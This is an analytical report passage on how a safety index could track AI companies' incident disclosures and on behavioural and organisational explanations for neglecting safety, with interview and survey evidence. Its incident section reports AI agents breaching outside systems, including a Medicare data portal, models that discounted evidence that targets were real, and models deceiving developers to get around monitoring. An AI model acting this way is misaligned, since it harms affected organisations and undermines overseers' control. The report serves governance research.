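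The definitions also leave out many near misses. California's law will usually not require a report if an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers and nobody is hurt. It makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The EU's definition is wider, since a breach could involve personal data or damage to property, but the harm still has to be serious.

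Confidentiality makes companies more likely to describe a weakness frankly, because attackers and competitors can't read about it. But it also means that neither law gives an index much information. California's summary will not name companies, so it could show that incidents are becoming more common but not which companies had them. Neither law includes the organisation whose system an agent broke into among the recipients of incident reports.

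### What an index would have missed in 2026

The incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026 are a good test of how quickly an index would record a problem. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, but an index that stopped collecting evidence at the end of June would have recorded few or none of them.

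Real reviews did something similar. The MIT team gathered its company documents in January and February, and the latest AI Safety Index also stopped collecting evidence too early. The AI Incident Database was updated throughout, but its roundup for May to July left out several incidents involving agents because the editors processed them after the cut-off.

The timing was worse in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The two dates alone do not show whether OpenAI was slow to notice the breach or slow to report it, and a failure of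 monitoring would need a different remedy from a failure of disclosure.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

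Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima form includes a tick-box for "network isolation from external access" during testing. A developer could tick it in good faith and still have this accident. An index that relied on the form would list containment as a reported action, and readers would learn that it had failed only from the incident.

Each incident entry in an index should record when the incident happened, when the company discovered it, when the company told the affected organisation and the authorities, and when it told the public. Editors should add late disclosures to the period in which the incident occurred but keep the original edition available. Readers could then see that an edition published in July looked reassuring because the evidence was not yet public.

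### Avoiding a reward for silence

Subtracting points from a developer's score for each incident would be a mistake, because it would reward developers for detecting and publishing fewer incidents. Suppose two developers each have 20 escapes by AI agents in a year. The first monitors its agents closely, discovers 16 escapes and publishes all of them. The second discovers four and publishes two. If every published incident costs one point, the second developer scores 14 points higher, and it could improve its score further by monitoring less.

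For the same reason, OpenAI's 19 cases and Anthropic's four do not show that OpenAI's agents misbehave five times as often. OpenAI's list covers misbehaviour by its agents generally, while Anthropic's covers only break-ins during one kind of test. The companies may also have run very different numbers of tests, and one may have searched its records more carefully than the other. A third developer that has published no incidents could have safer models than either company, or it could have worse monitoring.

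An index can avoid this by keeping the incident log separate from the level of response. A developer would earn a higher level for showing that it monitors its agents, informs affected organisations quickly and fixes the cause. The top level would also require an outsider to confirm this. If a developer has published no incidents and no outsider has checked its monitoring, the entry should be "not assessed" rather than zero incidents. If outsiders later find an incident that the developer concealed, its level for disclosure should be lowered.

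A smaller problem with giving credit for disclosure is that a company could publish dozens of trivial cases and leave out a serious one. Even a long public list can be incomplete. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about far more incidents than it published.

Regulators are well placed to check for such gaps because they can compare confidential reports with what a company has published. They could confirm whether the public list leaves out any serious incident without releasing the details. An index can't get that confirmation from the press or a questionnaire, and it would stop a company from improving its record just by keeping quiet.

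## Behavioural explanations for adopting or neglecting safety measures

An empty cell in an index may reflect a lack of knowledge or a lack of will, and training would help only with a lack of knowledge. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have offered several explanations for such neglect. Each implies a pattern researchers could look for in an index, for example in which risks companies deal with first or in what they do in the years after an accident.

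### Capability, opportunity and motivation

COM-B is a model in which behaviour depends on capability, opportunity and motivation. *The behaviour change wheel* (Michie, van Stralen and West, 2011) proposed it because designers of public health programmes often pick a method, such as an education campaign, without analysing the behaviour they want to change. Capability is a person's psychological and physical capacity for the behaviour, including knowledge and skills. Opportunity is everything outside the person that makes the behaviour possible or prompts it. Motivation is all the brain processes that energise and direct behaviour, including habits and emotions as well as conscious decisions.

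Each of the three has two parts. The table applies them to an invented case in which an engineer at an AI company sees a safety incident and doesn't report it.

| Part | What it covers | What might stop the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capability | Strength, stamina, bodily skill | Rarely a problem in office work |
| Psychological capability | Knowledge and reasoning | Doesn't know which events count as incidents |
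| Physical opportunity | Time, tools, surroundings | The form takes three hours and the release is tomorrow |
| Social opportunity | Culture and shared ways of thinking | Colleagues have no word for a near miss except "bug" |
| Reflective motivation | Evaluations and plans | Thinks a report would change nothing |
| Automatic motivation | Emotions, impulses, habits | Dreads telling the manager |

These parts influence one another. A shorter form gives an engineer more opportunity to report incidents, and one who has reported a few without trouble may dread the next report less.

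Michie and colleagues reviewed 19 earlier frameworks and identified nine things an intervention can do: educate, persuade, reward, punish, train, restrict, change the surroundings, give people an example to imitate, or remove barriers in other ways. A designer should choose the ones that supply whatever is missing.

Comparing people who do something with people who don't can miss obstacles that nearly all of them face. Michie and colleagues discuss research on why family doctors do or don't advise smokers to quit. Worry about harming the relationship with the patient explained part of the difference between doctors, so someone designing an intervention might try to reduce that worry. But doctors also have little time, and nobody rewards them for giving the advice. If nearly all doctors face these obstacles, the obstacles can't explain why some doctors give more advice than others, even if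 they greatly reduce how much advice doctors give overall.

The same problem affects an index. If none of 200 companies has a customer who asks for independent audits, comparing the companies won't show that such customers would make a difference. Researchers would have to find a company whose customers do ask, or persuade some customers to start asking.

Researchers can also use COM-B to explain almost any result after the fact. If a training course fails, they can always conclude that the staff lacked opportunity. To test the model, they have to say in advance which component is missing and predict which interventions will fail.

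### Audit trails in mid-size AI firms

In a 2022 essay, Saeri makes such a diagnosis for audit trails, which are records detailed enough for an outsider to check later how developers built an AI system. An audit trail might show where the training data came from, who gave permission to use it and which people the product could put at risk.

The essay first chooses an actor, development teams in mid-size AI firms, and an action they should take, documenting their work. There are at least tens or hundreds of such firms, and Saeri thinks behavioural methods work best at that scale, when many people or firms share the same influences. He suggests that other methods may work better for a single organisation or a small group. This is an important limit for an index, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

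To illustrate how the diagnosis works, Saeri imagined the results of interviews and surveys in these firms, so the observations in the table are not evidence about real companies. He also suggested the interventions, but he listed them by type and did not pair each one with an observation.

| Imagined observation | What is missing | An intervention that might supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Teams know of audit trails in other industries but have never used one | Psychological capability | Training sessions |
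| Release cycles are too chaotic for even internal records | Physical opportunity | Time or dedicated staff for documentation |
| Detailed records of customers' data could breach privacy rules | Opportunity | Case studies of firms that keep records and comply |
| Some think small firms already face too much regulation | Reflective motivation | Information on the benefits of audit trails |

The privacy row shows why a diagnosis needs detail. Case studies could be enough if firms wrongly believe that the law forbids such records, but if the law does forbid them, firms need a different kind of record or a change in the law.

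The last step is to choose an intervention that suits both the obstacle and the organisation that wants the change. In the essay, that organisation is a respected non-profit with little money and no power to fine anybody. It could help build documentation software, but that might achieve little in firms with no habit of documenting. A prize for the best audit trail would be easy to run on a large scale but might not influence firms that don't expect to win. Saeri would therefore test the chosen intervention in a pilot before expanding it.

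An index could record when each firm starts keeping an audit trail. If lack of time is the main obstacle, firms that hire documentation staff are likely to start one soon afterwards, while firms that only receive a leaflet on the benefits are not.

### Private incentives

The essay does not explain why a firm would give its teams so little time. Saeri's conference-style poster, *Four behavioural lenses on AI as a socio-technical transition*, adds the question of who wins and who loses, which is where economists would start.

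Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $5 billion harm by one percentage point. It prevents an expected $50 million of harm, so society gains far more than the measure costs. But if the firm would bear only a tenth of the harm, and customers and strangers the rest, the measure saves the firm an expected $5 million, so a firm that considers only its own costs will not adopt it.

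In general, such a firm adopts a measure when

$$a \times \Delta p \times H > C$$

where $a$ is the share of the harm that the firm would bear, $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the chance of harm, $H$ is the size of the harm and $C$ is the cost of the measure. Here the firm would adopt it only if it bore more than a fifth of the harm. A law that made the firm compensate its victims could achieve this, but only if the firm could pay. A firm worth $800 million can't lose more than that, so even under full liability the measure would save it just $8 million. A customer who insisted on the measure and brought in $6 million of extra profit would change the decision without any law, because the firm's total gain would be $11 million.

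If this explanation is right, a company's response to a risk should depend on its own share of the harm rather than the total harm. The MIT company review is consistent with this. Companies in sectors vulnerable to a risk acknowledged it more often, and the experts' severity ratings made no clear difference. But securities law requires companies to tell investors about risks to the business, so their documents would show this pattern even if they spent equally on every risk. Reported or verified actions would test the explanation better than acknowledgements do.

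A change in who pays would be an even better test. If a country began to make banks refund customers who lose money to cloned voices, banks there should soon reach higher levels of adoption for measures against fraud. Their levels for environmental harm should not change, nor should the levels of banks elsewhere.

### Competition between developers

The firm in this example decides alone, but a developer with rivals has another reason to cut back on safety, since time spent on tests may let a competitor finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this idea mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*.

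In the model, $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its system succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

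The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level and one considers lowering its level slightly. For each unit of safety it gives up, its chance of winning rises by $1/\mu$. Winning is worth $s$ to it and a rival's win is worth $s(1-e)$, so the extra chance brings a gain of $se/\mu$. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases it has only made a disaster more likely. No team wants to change its level when the gain equals the loss:

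$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\quad\text{so}\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar results for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $\mu=1$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
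|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, $e=1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, $e=1$ | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, $e=0.5$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, $e=0.5$ | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger here, but extra teams can reduce it in other cases. When capability matters much more than risk-taking ($\mu=5$) and teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster at an enmity of $e=0.5$ is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

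In the model, the race is more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities than when they don't. The leader then needs only to stay ahead of the team in second place, so its safety level depends on the size of its lead. With $e=1$, a lead of 0.3 supports a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 0.1 supports only 0.1. Public leaderboards now give developers a rough idea of these leads. This result isn't an argument against publishing an index of safety measures, because the teams in the model already predict one another's safety choices correctly.

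The model makes strong assumptions, namely that there is one winner, that safety always slows a team down, and that nobody outside the race can intervene. In reality, several developers sell competing AI models at once and release new ones every few months. In the forum discussion *AI arms race*, a reader suggested that developers may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world, and proposed adding a government regulator to the model. In the simplest case, if a regulator could hold five teams with $e=1$ to a safety level of 0.9, the chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 10 per cent without putting any team at a disadvantage. A developer might therefore support a rule for everyone while refusing to follow it alone.

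Researchers could compare when developers relax their safety policies with when rivals catch up. Anthropic's decision fits the model well, since the company explicitly made pausing depend partly on its competitors. The ranking of developers on the AI Safety Index is weaker evidence. In the model, when teams know only their own capability, the most capable ones choose the most safety, and the makers of the most capable AI systems do score best on the index. But they are also rich enough to hire large safety teams, which could explain their scores.

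### Institutional pressure and imitation

Companies copy both precautions and shortcuts from one another. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) describes three processes by which organisations in the same field become so alike.

Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations that a company depends on. For example, a bank might refuse to buy software from any supplier without an AI policy. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who don't know what works copy a company that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions. For example, security engineers with similar training take similar ideas of good practice from one employer to the next.

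Imitation is probably especially common in AI safety, where companies have little evidence about which measures reduce harm. Imitation can also spread bad practice. If the first well-known safety framework contains a vague promise, other companies may copy that promise along with the rest. Shared wording and omissions would therefore be better evidence of copying than the fact that two companies have a framework.

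Similar practices alone are weak evidence of why organisations adopted them. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* notes that many researchers treated similarity between organisations as the cause of a practice spreading, although the original theory treated it as a possible result. Two banks may have matching AI policies because they hired the same law firm, or because each found the obvious answer to the same problem.

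Adoption dates help to separate the three processes. Coercion should produce a cluster of new policies around a legal deadline or a large customer's demand, and only among the companies subject to that deadline or demand. Imitation should begin with a prominent company and spread first to companies that resemble it or have close ties to it. Under professional influence, adoption should come after a company hires staff from somewhere that already uses the measure.

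### Adopting a policy in form only

A company may copy a policy without changing its daily work. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why this symbolic adoption can last for years without anyone planning to deceive.

Meyer and Rowan argue that society comes to regard certain departments, job titles and procedures as signs of a responsible organisation. An organisation that has them gains trust and money whether or not they improve its work. But the procedures are general, while the work varies from case to case, so following them strictly would often hinder it. The organisation therefore keeps the procedures on paper and lets staff do the work as they see fit, a separation Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

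Decoupling survives because people avoid the information that would expose it. Meyer and Rowan observe that hospitals try to ignore data on cure rates and that schools "produce students, not learning." Managers assume that their staff are competent and acting in good faith, and inspections become a formality. At an AI company, an ethics committee might meet every month while nobody counts how many releases it has changed.

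Meyer and Rowan think that organisations whose practice differs from their policy are often acting in good faith, and that committed staff work informally to make things turn out well. Practice could therefore be less safe than the policy implies but still safer than a sceptic would expect. Meyer and Rowan also predict that organisations in the same industry will look alike on paper but differ widely in what they do.

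The gap between policy and practice should be widest where results are hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan contrast schools with carmakers, whose customers and governments can inspect each car. Among the policies in an index, a bank's policy on fraud should match its practice fairly closely, because the bank can count its losses every day. A policy on loss of human agency could diverge from practice much more easily, because few companies would notice if it failed.

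The AI Company Data Initiative found that far more companies report board or committee oversight of AI than report a register of their AI models. This looks like symbolic adoption, because a committee would have trouble overseeing models it has no list of. But the companies may also have only just started, or may keep registers without publishing them. Researchers could distinguish symbolic adopters from beginners by following the same companies for several years, since only the beginners should go on to report registers.

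Unauthorised use of AI is more ambiguous. BIT (2025), a behavioural research consultancy, warns that employees bring their own AI tools to work before their employers have planned for it. This can happen in a company that has no AI policy, or in a company that has one and whose managers sincerely try to enforce it. Interviews with staff distinguish these cases better than public documents do.

### Gradual acceptance of warning signs

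A policy that once guided daily work can also weaken gradually. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, traces this process through the loss of the American space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-ring seals in Challenger's booster rockets on earlier flights, and pieces of foam had struck shuttles for years before one fatally damaged Columbia. NASA's engineers knew about both problems and had repeatedly judged them safe.

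Before the Challenger disaster, three kinds of signal misled NASA about damage to the shuttle. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. The rest became routine, until familiar damage looked like proof that the shuttle was behaving as expected. One repair was a heat-resistant putty around the O-rings, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

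Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision looks reasonable next to the last one, and nobody compares it with the original standard. For example, an AI developer might release a new model if its agents break the rules of a test at most 20 per cent more often than the previous model's agents did. After ten releases, the agents could be breaking the rules about six times as often ($1.2^{10}\approx 6.2$).

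Money and deadlines mattered at NASA too. Managers halted flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but the schedule left no time for a thorough study of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Vaughan's explanation is therefore close to the one based on private incentives, but differs on what people believed. According to Psych Safety's summary of Vaughan's 1996 book on Challenger, Vaughan found that nobody broke the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk, whereas the usual account was that managers knowingly overrode engineers to keep to the schedule.

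An outsider can't see that difference in a public policy document, but internal records could show it. A company that has calculated that a safeguard costs too much should have a memo comparing costs with risks. A company that has gradually accepted a warning sign should instead have a series of sincere technical reports, each concluding that the system is safe. The remedies also differ. Higher fines would change the first company's calculation but might do little at the second, whose staff don't think they are taking a risk.

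Accidents interrupt the process only for a while. After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers involved, changed its review procedures and set up a new safety office. Some of the improvements later disappeared. Vaughan says this usually happens because attention fades and daily work draws people back to old habits. She adds that nobody can know how far this was true of NASA, because political and budget decisions also undermined the changes.

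### Limited attention and diffusion of responsibility

An organisation can neglect a risk without deciding to. Suppose an AI company has five risk assessors who each work 200 days a year, and a proper assessment takes 60 days of work. They can complete 16 assessments a year, so eight of the 24 MIT risks will have to wait. If the team starts with whatever a customer, journalist or director asked about most recently, the same eight may wait every year.

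If this explanation is right, we would expect organisations to respond more to news and complaints than to the severity of a risk. A risk that has produced a dramatic incident would get attention quickly, while a slow one such as power centralisation would get little. Small companies would leave more cells empty than large ones, even when both have the same incentives.

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each person or organisation does less because others could also act. Psychologists have observed it in emergencies, where a bystander is often less likely to help when other people are present. The volunteer's dilemma, from game theory, is a version that doesn't depend on psychology. Suppose any one of several companies could fix a fault in shared software for $2 million, and every company would gain $10 million if somebody fixed it. Each company would benefit from paying for the repair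 if no other company did, but would prefer that another paid.

If the companies can't coordinate and all reason the same way, each will leave the fault alone with a probability that makes acting and waiting equally attractive. With two companies, that probability is 20 per cent, and the chance that neither acts is 4 per cent. With five companies, each leaves the fault alone 67 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 13 per cent.

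AI products often have long supply chains where this could happen. When a bank's customer-service AI agent leaks private data, the bank may have assumed that the software firm tested it, the software firm may have relied on the model's developer, and the developer may have tested the model without the bank's data. A similar weakness can arise inside one organisation, because extra reviewers add little protection if they all trust the same analysis. NASA's formal review before each launch had four levels and was open to everyone, but Vaughan found that the senior reviewers all depended on the same project groups for their information.

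### Whether models of individuals explain organisations

Most of COM-B's terms describe a person. A company has no emotions or brain processes, so a critic can fairly ask whether the model explains anything about OpenAI or a bank. Institutional sociologists, as Schneiberg and Clemens describe them, go further and see both organisations and individuals as products of the cultural models around them as much as sums of smaller units and interests. A manager who explains why the company has an ethics committee may just be repeating the reason managers are supposed to give.

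NASA's history supports the critics. It replaced the managers involved in the Challenger decision, but 17 years later different people made the same kind of mistake. Vaughan concludes that organisations must look beyond individual failure to the budgets, structures and culture that made the decisions seem sensible.

An organisation acts only through people. One person approves a release, and another decides not to fund another month of tests. An index that doesn't identify who needs to act is of little use to anyone who wants to change the result. COM-B also doesn't blame individuals by default. Michie and colleagues give no priority to the individual, the group or the environment, and they count anything outside the person as part of opportunity. On that reading, NASA changed the people but left much of their opportunity unchanged.

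This reply works well for designing an intervention, but it doesn't remove the difficulty with capability. An organisation can contain all the necessary knowledge without the person in charge having it. PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US health agency, highlights this part of Vaughan's analysis, where knowledge was scattered across separate groups. Calling such an organisation "capable" would be misleading. Researchers should instead diagnose each role separately: the engineer who sees the warning, the manager who decides on the release and the board that sets the budget.

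Britain's Department for Transport combines the two levels in its preparations for AI. The department's *A behavioural science and systems thinking approach* uses a map of connected behaviours to help staff choose which one to change, then recommends tools such as Michie and colleagues' wheel for designing the intervention. A similar combination makes sense for an index, because incentives, competition and institutional pressure are better predictors of which companies will neglect a risk, while COM-B is better for finding out what would help a particular team to act.

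### What each explanation predicts

Several explanations predict the same pattern, so finding that pattern in an index would not distinguish between them. The table marks these cases with matching letters.

Private incentives and limited attention both imply that companies respond most to risks that hurt them (A). A risk that costs companies a lot but rarely makes the news would help distinguish the two explanations. Companies should respond strongly to it if incentives drive their behaviour, and weakly if limited attention does.

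Private incentives and diffusion of responsibility both predict that companies will neglect safety measures when many of them contribute to a harm (B). To help separate the two explanations, a regulator could name one company as responsible for checking a shared system without changing who pays for failures. If the checks then improve, diffusion of responsibility was probably part of the problem.

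Organisations may loosen safety standards because rivals are catching up or because staff have grown used to warning signs (C). Comparing the timing of each change with competitors' releases and with earlier harmless incidents would help to distinguish these two causes.

Organisations in a sector could have matching policies because of legal pressure, imitation or symbolic adoption (D). Researchers can use adoption dates to distinguish legal pressure from imitation, but they need evidence about daily practice to identify symbolic adoption, which may result from either.

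A burst of activity after an accident, followed by a decline, fits both limited attention and the acceptance of warning signs (E). People stop discussing the problem if their attention has moved on, whereas people who have come to accept it keep discussing it and concluding that it is safe.

| Explanation | Across risks | Across sectors | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| COM-B | Low levels where staff lack capability, opportunity or motivation | An intervention works only where it supplies what is missing | Levels rise after somebody supplies it |
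| Private incentives | High levels where the company bears much of the harm (A); low levels where many companies share it (B) | High levels where laws or customers make companies pay | Levels rise when losses shift to the company |
| Competition | Low levels where safety delays a release | Low levels where rivals are close | Standards loosen as rivals catch up (C) |
| Institutional pressure | High levels where regulators, customers or professions expect action | Similar policies among companies under the same pressure (D) | Levels jump near deadlines or follow new hires |
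| Imitation | High levels on risks that prominent companies address | Similar policies among companies that watch one another (D) | Policies spread outwards from a prominent company |
| Symbolic adoption | Widest gap between policy and practice where results are hard to judge | Similar policies (D) but different practice | The gap persists |
| Acceptance of warning signs | Standards loosen most where warnings are frequent and harmless | Standards loosen most where schedules are tight | Standards loosen gradually (C), tighten after an accident, then loosen again (E) |
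| Limited attention | High levels on risks that recently hurt the company or its peers (A) | Low levels where companies have few specialists | Activity rises after an accident, then fades (E) |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Low levels where many organisations could act (B) | Low levels in long supply chains | Levels rise once one organisation has clear responsibility |

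## What surveys and interviews inside organisations show

To test most of these explanations, researchers need to know what happens inside an organisation, such as who can delay a product and what happens to people who try. They have mostly learned this by asking staff. Nearly all the interview studies concern "responsible AI", a broad label for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety, and many concentrate on fairness. Researchers have therefore learned much more from them about how companies deal with discrimination than about how they deal with AI misalignment.

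### Early interviews

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 whose responsible AI work directly affected products. They asked who was accountable for this work, how it figured in performance reviews and what would make it more effective.

Most organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially when the press reported a disaster. Some staff used this in meetings, asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Employers usually judged staff on work that brought in revenue, and most staff had trouble showing what their responsible AI work achieved. Eleven of the 26 did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model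 that was about to go into use.

It was also often unclear who was responsible for the work. People's seniority and personal contacts determined whether anyone listened to their concerns. At a later workshop, several groups recommended that people at many levels, from employees to board members, be able to veto an AI system without being overruled.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found similar problems when they asked about the obstacles to putting AI ethics into practice. They held 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting companies. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

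Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics staff but had launch deadlines to meet. Ethics staff had no authority to insist on changes, so they relied on persuasion. One staff member avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Persuasion required working relationships, which frequent reorganisations broke up. One intern had three bosses in three months. His team had to prove that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it, and he never saw evidence that strong. Another participant left a company because he expected that if a product went wrong, he would have to blow the whistle without protection.

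Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director who did not work on ethics. He told them he had never needed to consult the fairness team, because the company was well managed and fairness issues rarely came up. Academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

Both studies rely mainly on people whose job is to argue for more safety work, and they are likely to remember the arguments they lost. But the director's answer suggests that interviewing only managers would be worse, since a manager who never hears about a problem can sincerely report that there isn't one.

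### What has changed since

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In many of the studies published up to 2022, developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. More recent studies describe specialist jobs, regular fairness tests and compulsory checklists. Some companies now include safety documentation in their staff's performance targets.

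Most of this evidence compares different people at different companies, so part of the change may come from who took part. One study in the review avoids this problem by using interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

The main complaint is still that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development, which practitioners or researchers mention in more than 120 of the 161 studies. Teams working on responsible AI remain short of staff and have to fit their tests into product teams' schedules. Start-ups have even more trouble than large companies because they are struggling to survive and have no specialist teams.

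Lack of knowledge is about as common, again appearing in more than 120 studies. In one study, people tried to make a model fair by deleting the data on sex, even though it can often infer sex from other data. In another, practitioners ran every fairness test in a software package without understanding what the tests measured, then picked results to justify the model.

These counts don't mean that three-quarters of companies have these problems, because researchers may have interviewed staff from the same few companies many times, and people who study responsible AI usually ask about obstacles. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which would give them more reason to play down the problems than to exaggerate them.

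Practitioners named four things that persuade their employers to invest: tools that take less effort, long-term profit and reputation, demand from customers, and regulation. Some teams got support for work on explainability only after customers asked for it, which fits the private-incentives explanation especially well. Regulation seems to affect what people notice as well as what they do. European practitioners often traced their awareness of privacy to EU data protection law, and privacy came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns.

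Regulation can also lead organisations to adopt safety measures only symbolically. Deng and colleagues found organisations in finance, health care and recruitment that formally required fairness tests but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to run them. Practitioners elsewhere worried that their own reviews were becoming box-ticking and blamed a lack of time and money, so a policy that exists only on paper may have started as a sincere attempt that lacked resources.

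In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia and Oguine (2026) interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate the collections of hostile prompts that testers use to find weaknesses in a language model. They concluded that these practitioners' idea of risk overlooks the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. For example, an answer about the maximum dose of a painkiller might be useful to a nurse and dangerous to a suicidal teenager, but a test that scores only the answer would treat both cases the same. Giving testers more time and authority would not fix this unless they also changed what they look for.

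### Staff at the leading AI developers

There is much less evidence from the companies that build the most capable models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. When the interviews took place, in August and September 2025, seven of the 25 worked at a leading developer and four previously had. The questions covered whether AI would automate AI research, how companies would decide whether to release such systems, and what governments should do.

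Twenty of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Half of these expected companies to keep the models for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason given for keeping them internal was that release would help competitors (12 interviews), and the most common reason for releasing them was the need for revenue and investment (10 interviews). Participants were split on "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from governments or developers, but almost all favoured more transparency.

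Competition can make a company release a model early, or hide it where outsiders can't test it, though these are mostly predictions about future systems. The most vivid comment on money, that developers "need to raise another $20 billion every year", came from a start-up founder, not anyone at a leading developer.

Other accounts cover whether staff can raise concerns. TIME reported on a study for which the company Gladstone privately collected worries from staff at leading developers. One person described an employer with what the study called a "lax approach to safety". More recently, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for employee protections, interviewed current and former insiders. Its *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* reports that many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. People with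 a complaint are probably the most willing to talk to such groups, so neither source shows how common the problem is.

AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them and how their company evaluates concerns. An index needs this kind of information, but AIWI promises not to compare or rank companies. The promise should make staff more willing to answer, though it also means an index can't use the results to describe any single company.

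### Surveys of executives

Reuel, Connolly and colleagues surveyed executives at 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024 for *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024). They accepted only top executives who could see how their company made decisions on responsible AI, and excluded companies with annual revenue below $499 million. The 39 questions covered governance, risk management, staff skills and specific safeguards.

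The researchers then gave each company two scores out of 100. Organisational maturity measures policies, processes and leadership, while operational maturity measures whether the company has put safeguards into use. In organisational maturity, 9 per cent of companies reached the top level, which starts at 87.5. In operational maturity, 0.8 per cent did, and the average score was about 35. No company reached the top level in both.

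Reuel and colleagues interpret this as a gap between planning and practice, which it probably is, but the scoring exaggerates it. For organisational maturity, a company earned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points per question, depending on its progress. For operational maturity, each safeguard earned 100 points if it was fully in use and 0 otherwise. A company that was three-quarters of the way to fully implementing every measure would therefore score 75 for organisational maturity and 0 for operational maturity.

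The survey also asked about safeguards only for the risks a company considered relevant, so a company could score higher by naming fewer risks. Suppose a company has four of the five listed safeguards for privacy and none for anything else. It scores 80 if it names only privacy as a risk, but 20 if it also names three other risks with five listed safeguards each. Reuel and colleagues found that companies naming more risks had lower operational scores, and suggest that more risks make the work more complicated. The scoring rule alone could produce the same pattern. An index with a fixed list of risks avoids this problem, as long as companies don't decide which risks apply to them.

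Eighty-eight per cent of the organisations surveyed thought that the developers of general-purpose models, rather than the people using them, should deal with the risks of generative AI. This fits diffusion of responsibility, but a company with no access to a model's training may reasonably expect its developer to do most of this work.

### Why such figures can be too high

Executives have reasons to describe their company favourably, even anonymously, and may know its policies better than its daily practice. Companies that take the subject seriously are also more likely to answer. If 20 per cent of companies use a safeguard, and those companies are twice as likely as the others to take part, they will make up a third of the respondents. If a quarter of the remaining respondents wrongly believe that their company uses it too, the measured rate will be 50 per cent.

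The sample in Reuel and colleagues' survey was skewed in the same direction, because it focused on companies that had identified AI risks or expected regulation within five years. This excluded many of the companies likely to have done the least. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have given socially desirable answers and that companies willing to participate may differ from others.

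Respondents in different roles report different opinions as well as different facts. Only 13.4 per cent of the executives thought that responsible AI slows innovation and time to market, but the ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study described launch delays as one of the main sources of conflict. Both groups may be right, because responsible AI would not slow launches if product managers rejected every recommendation that would delay one.

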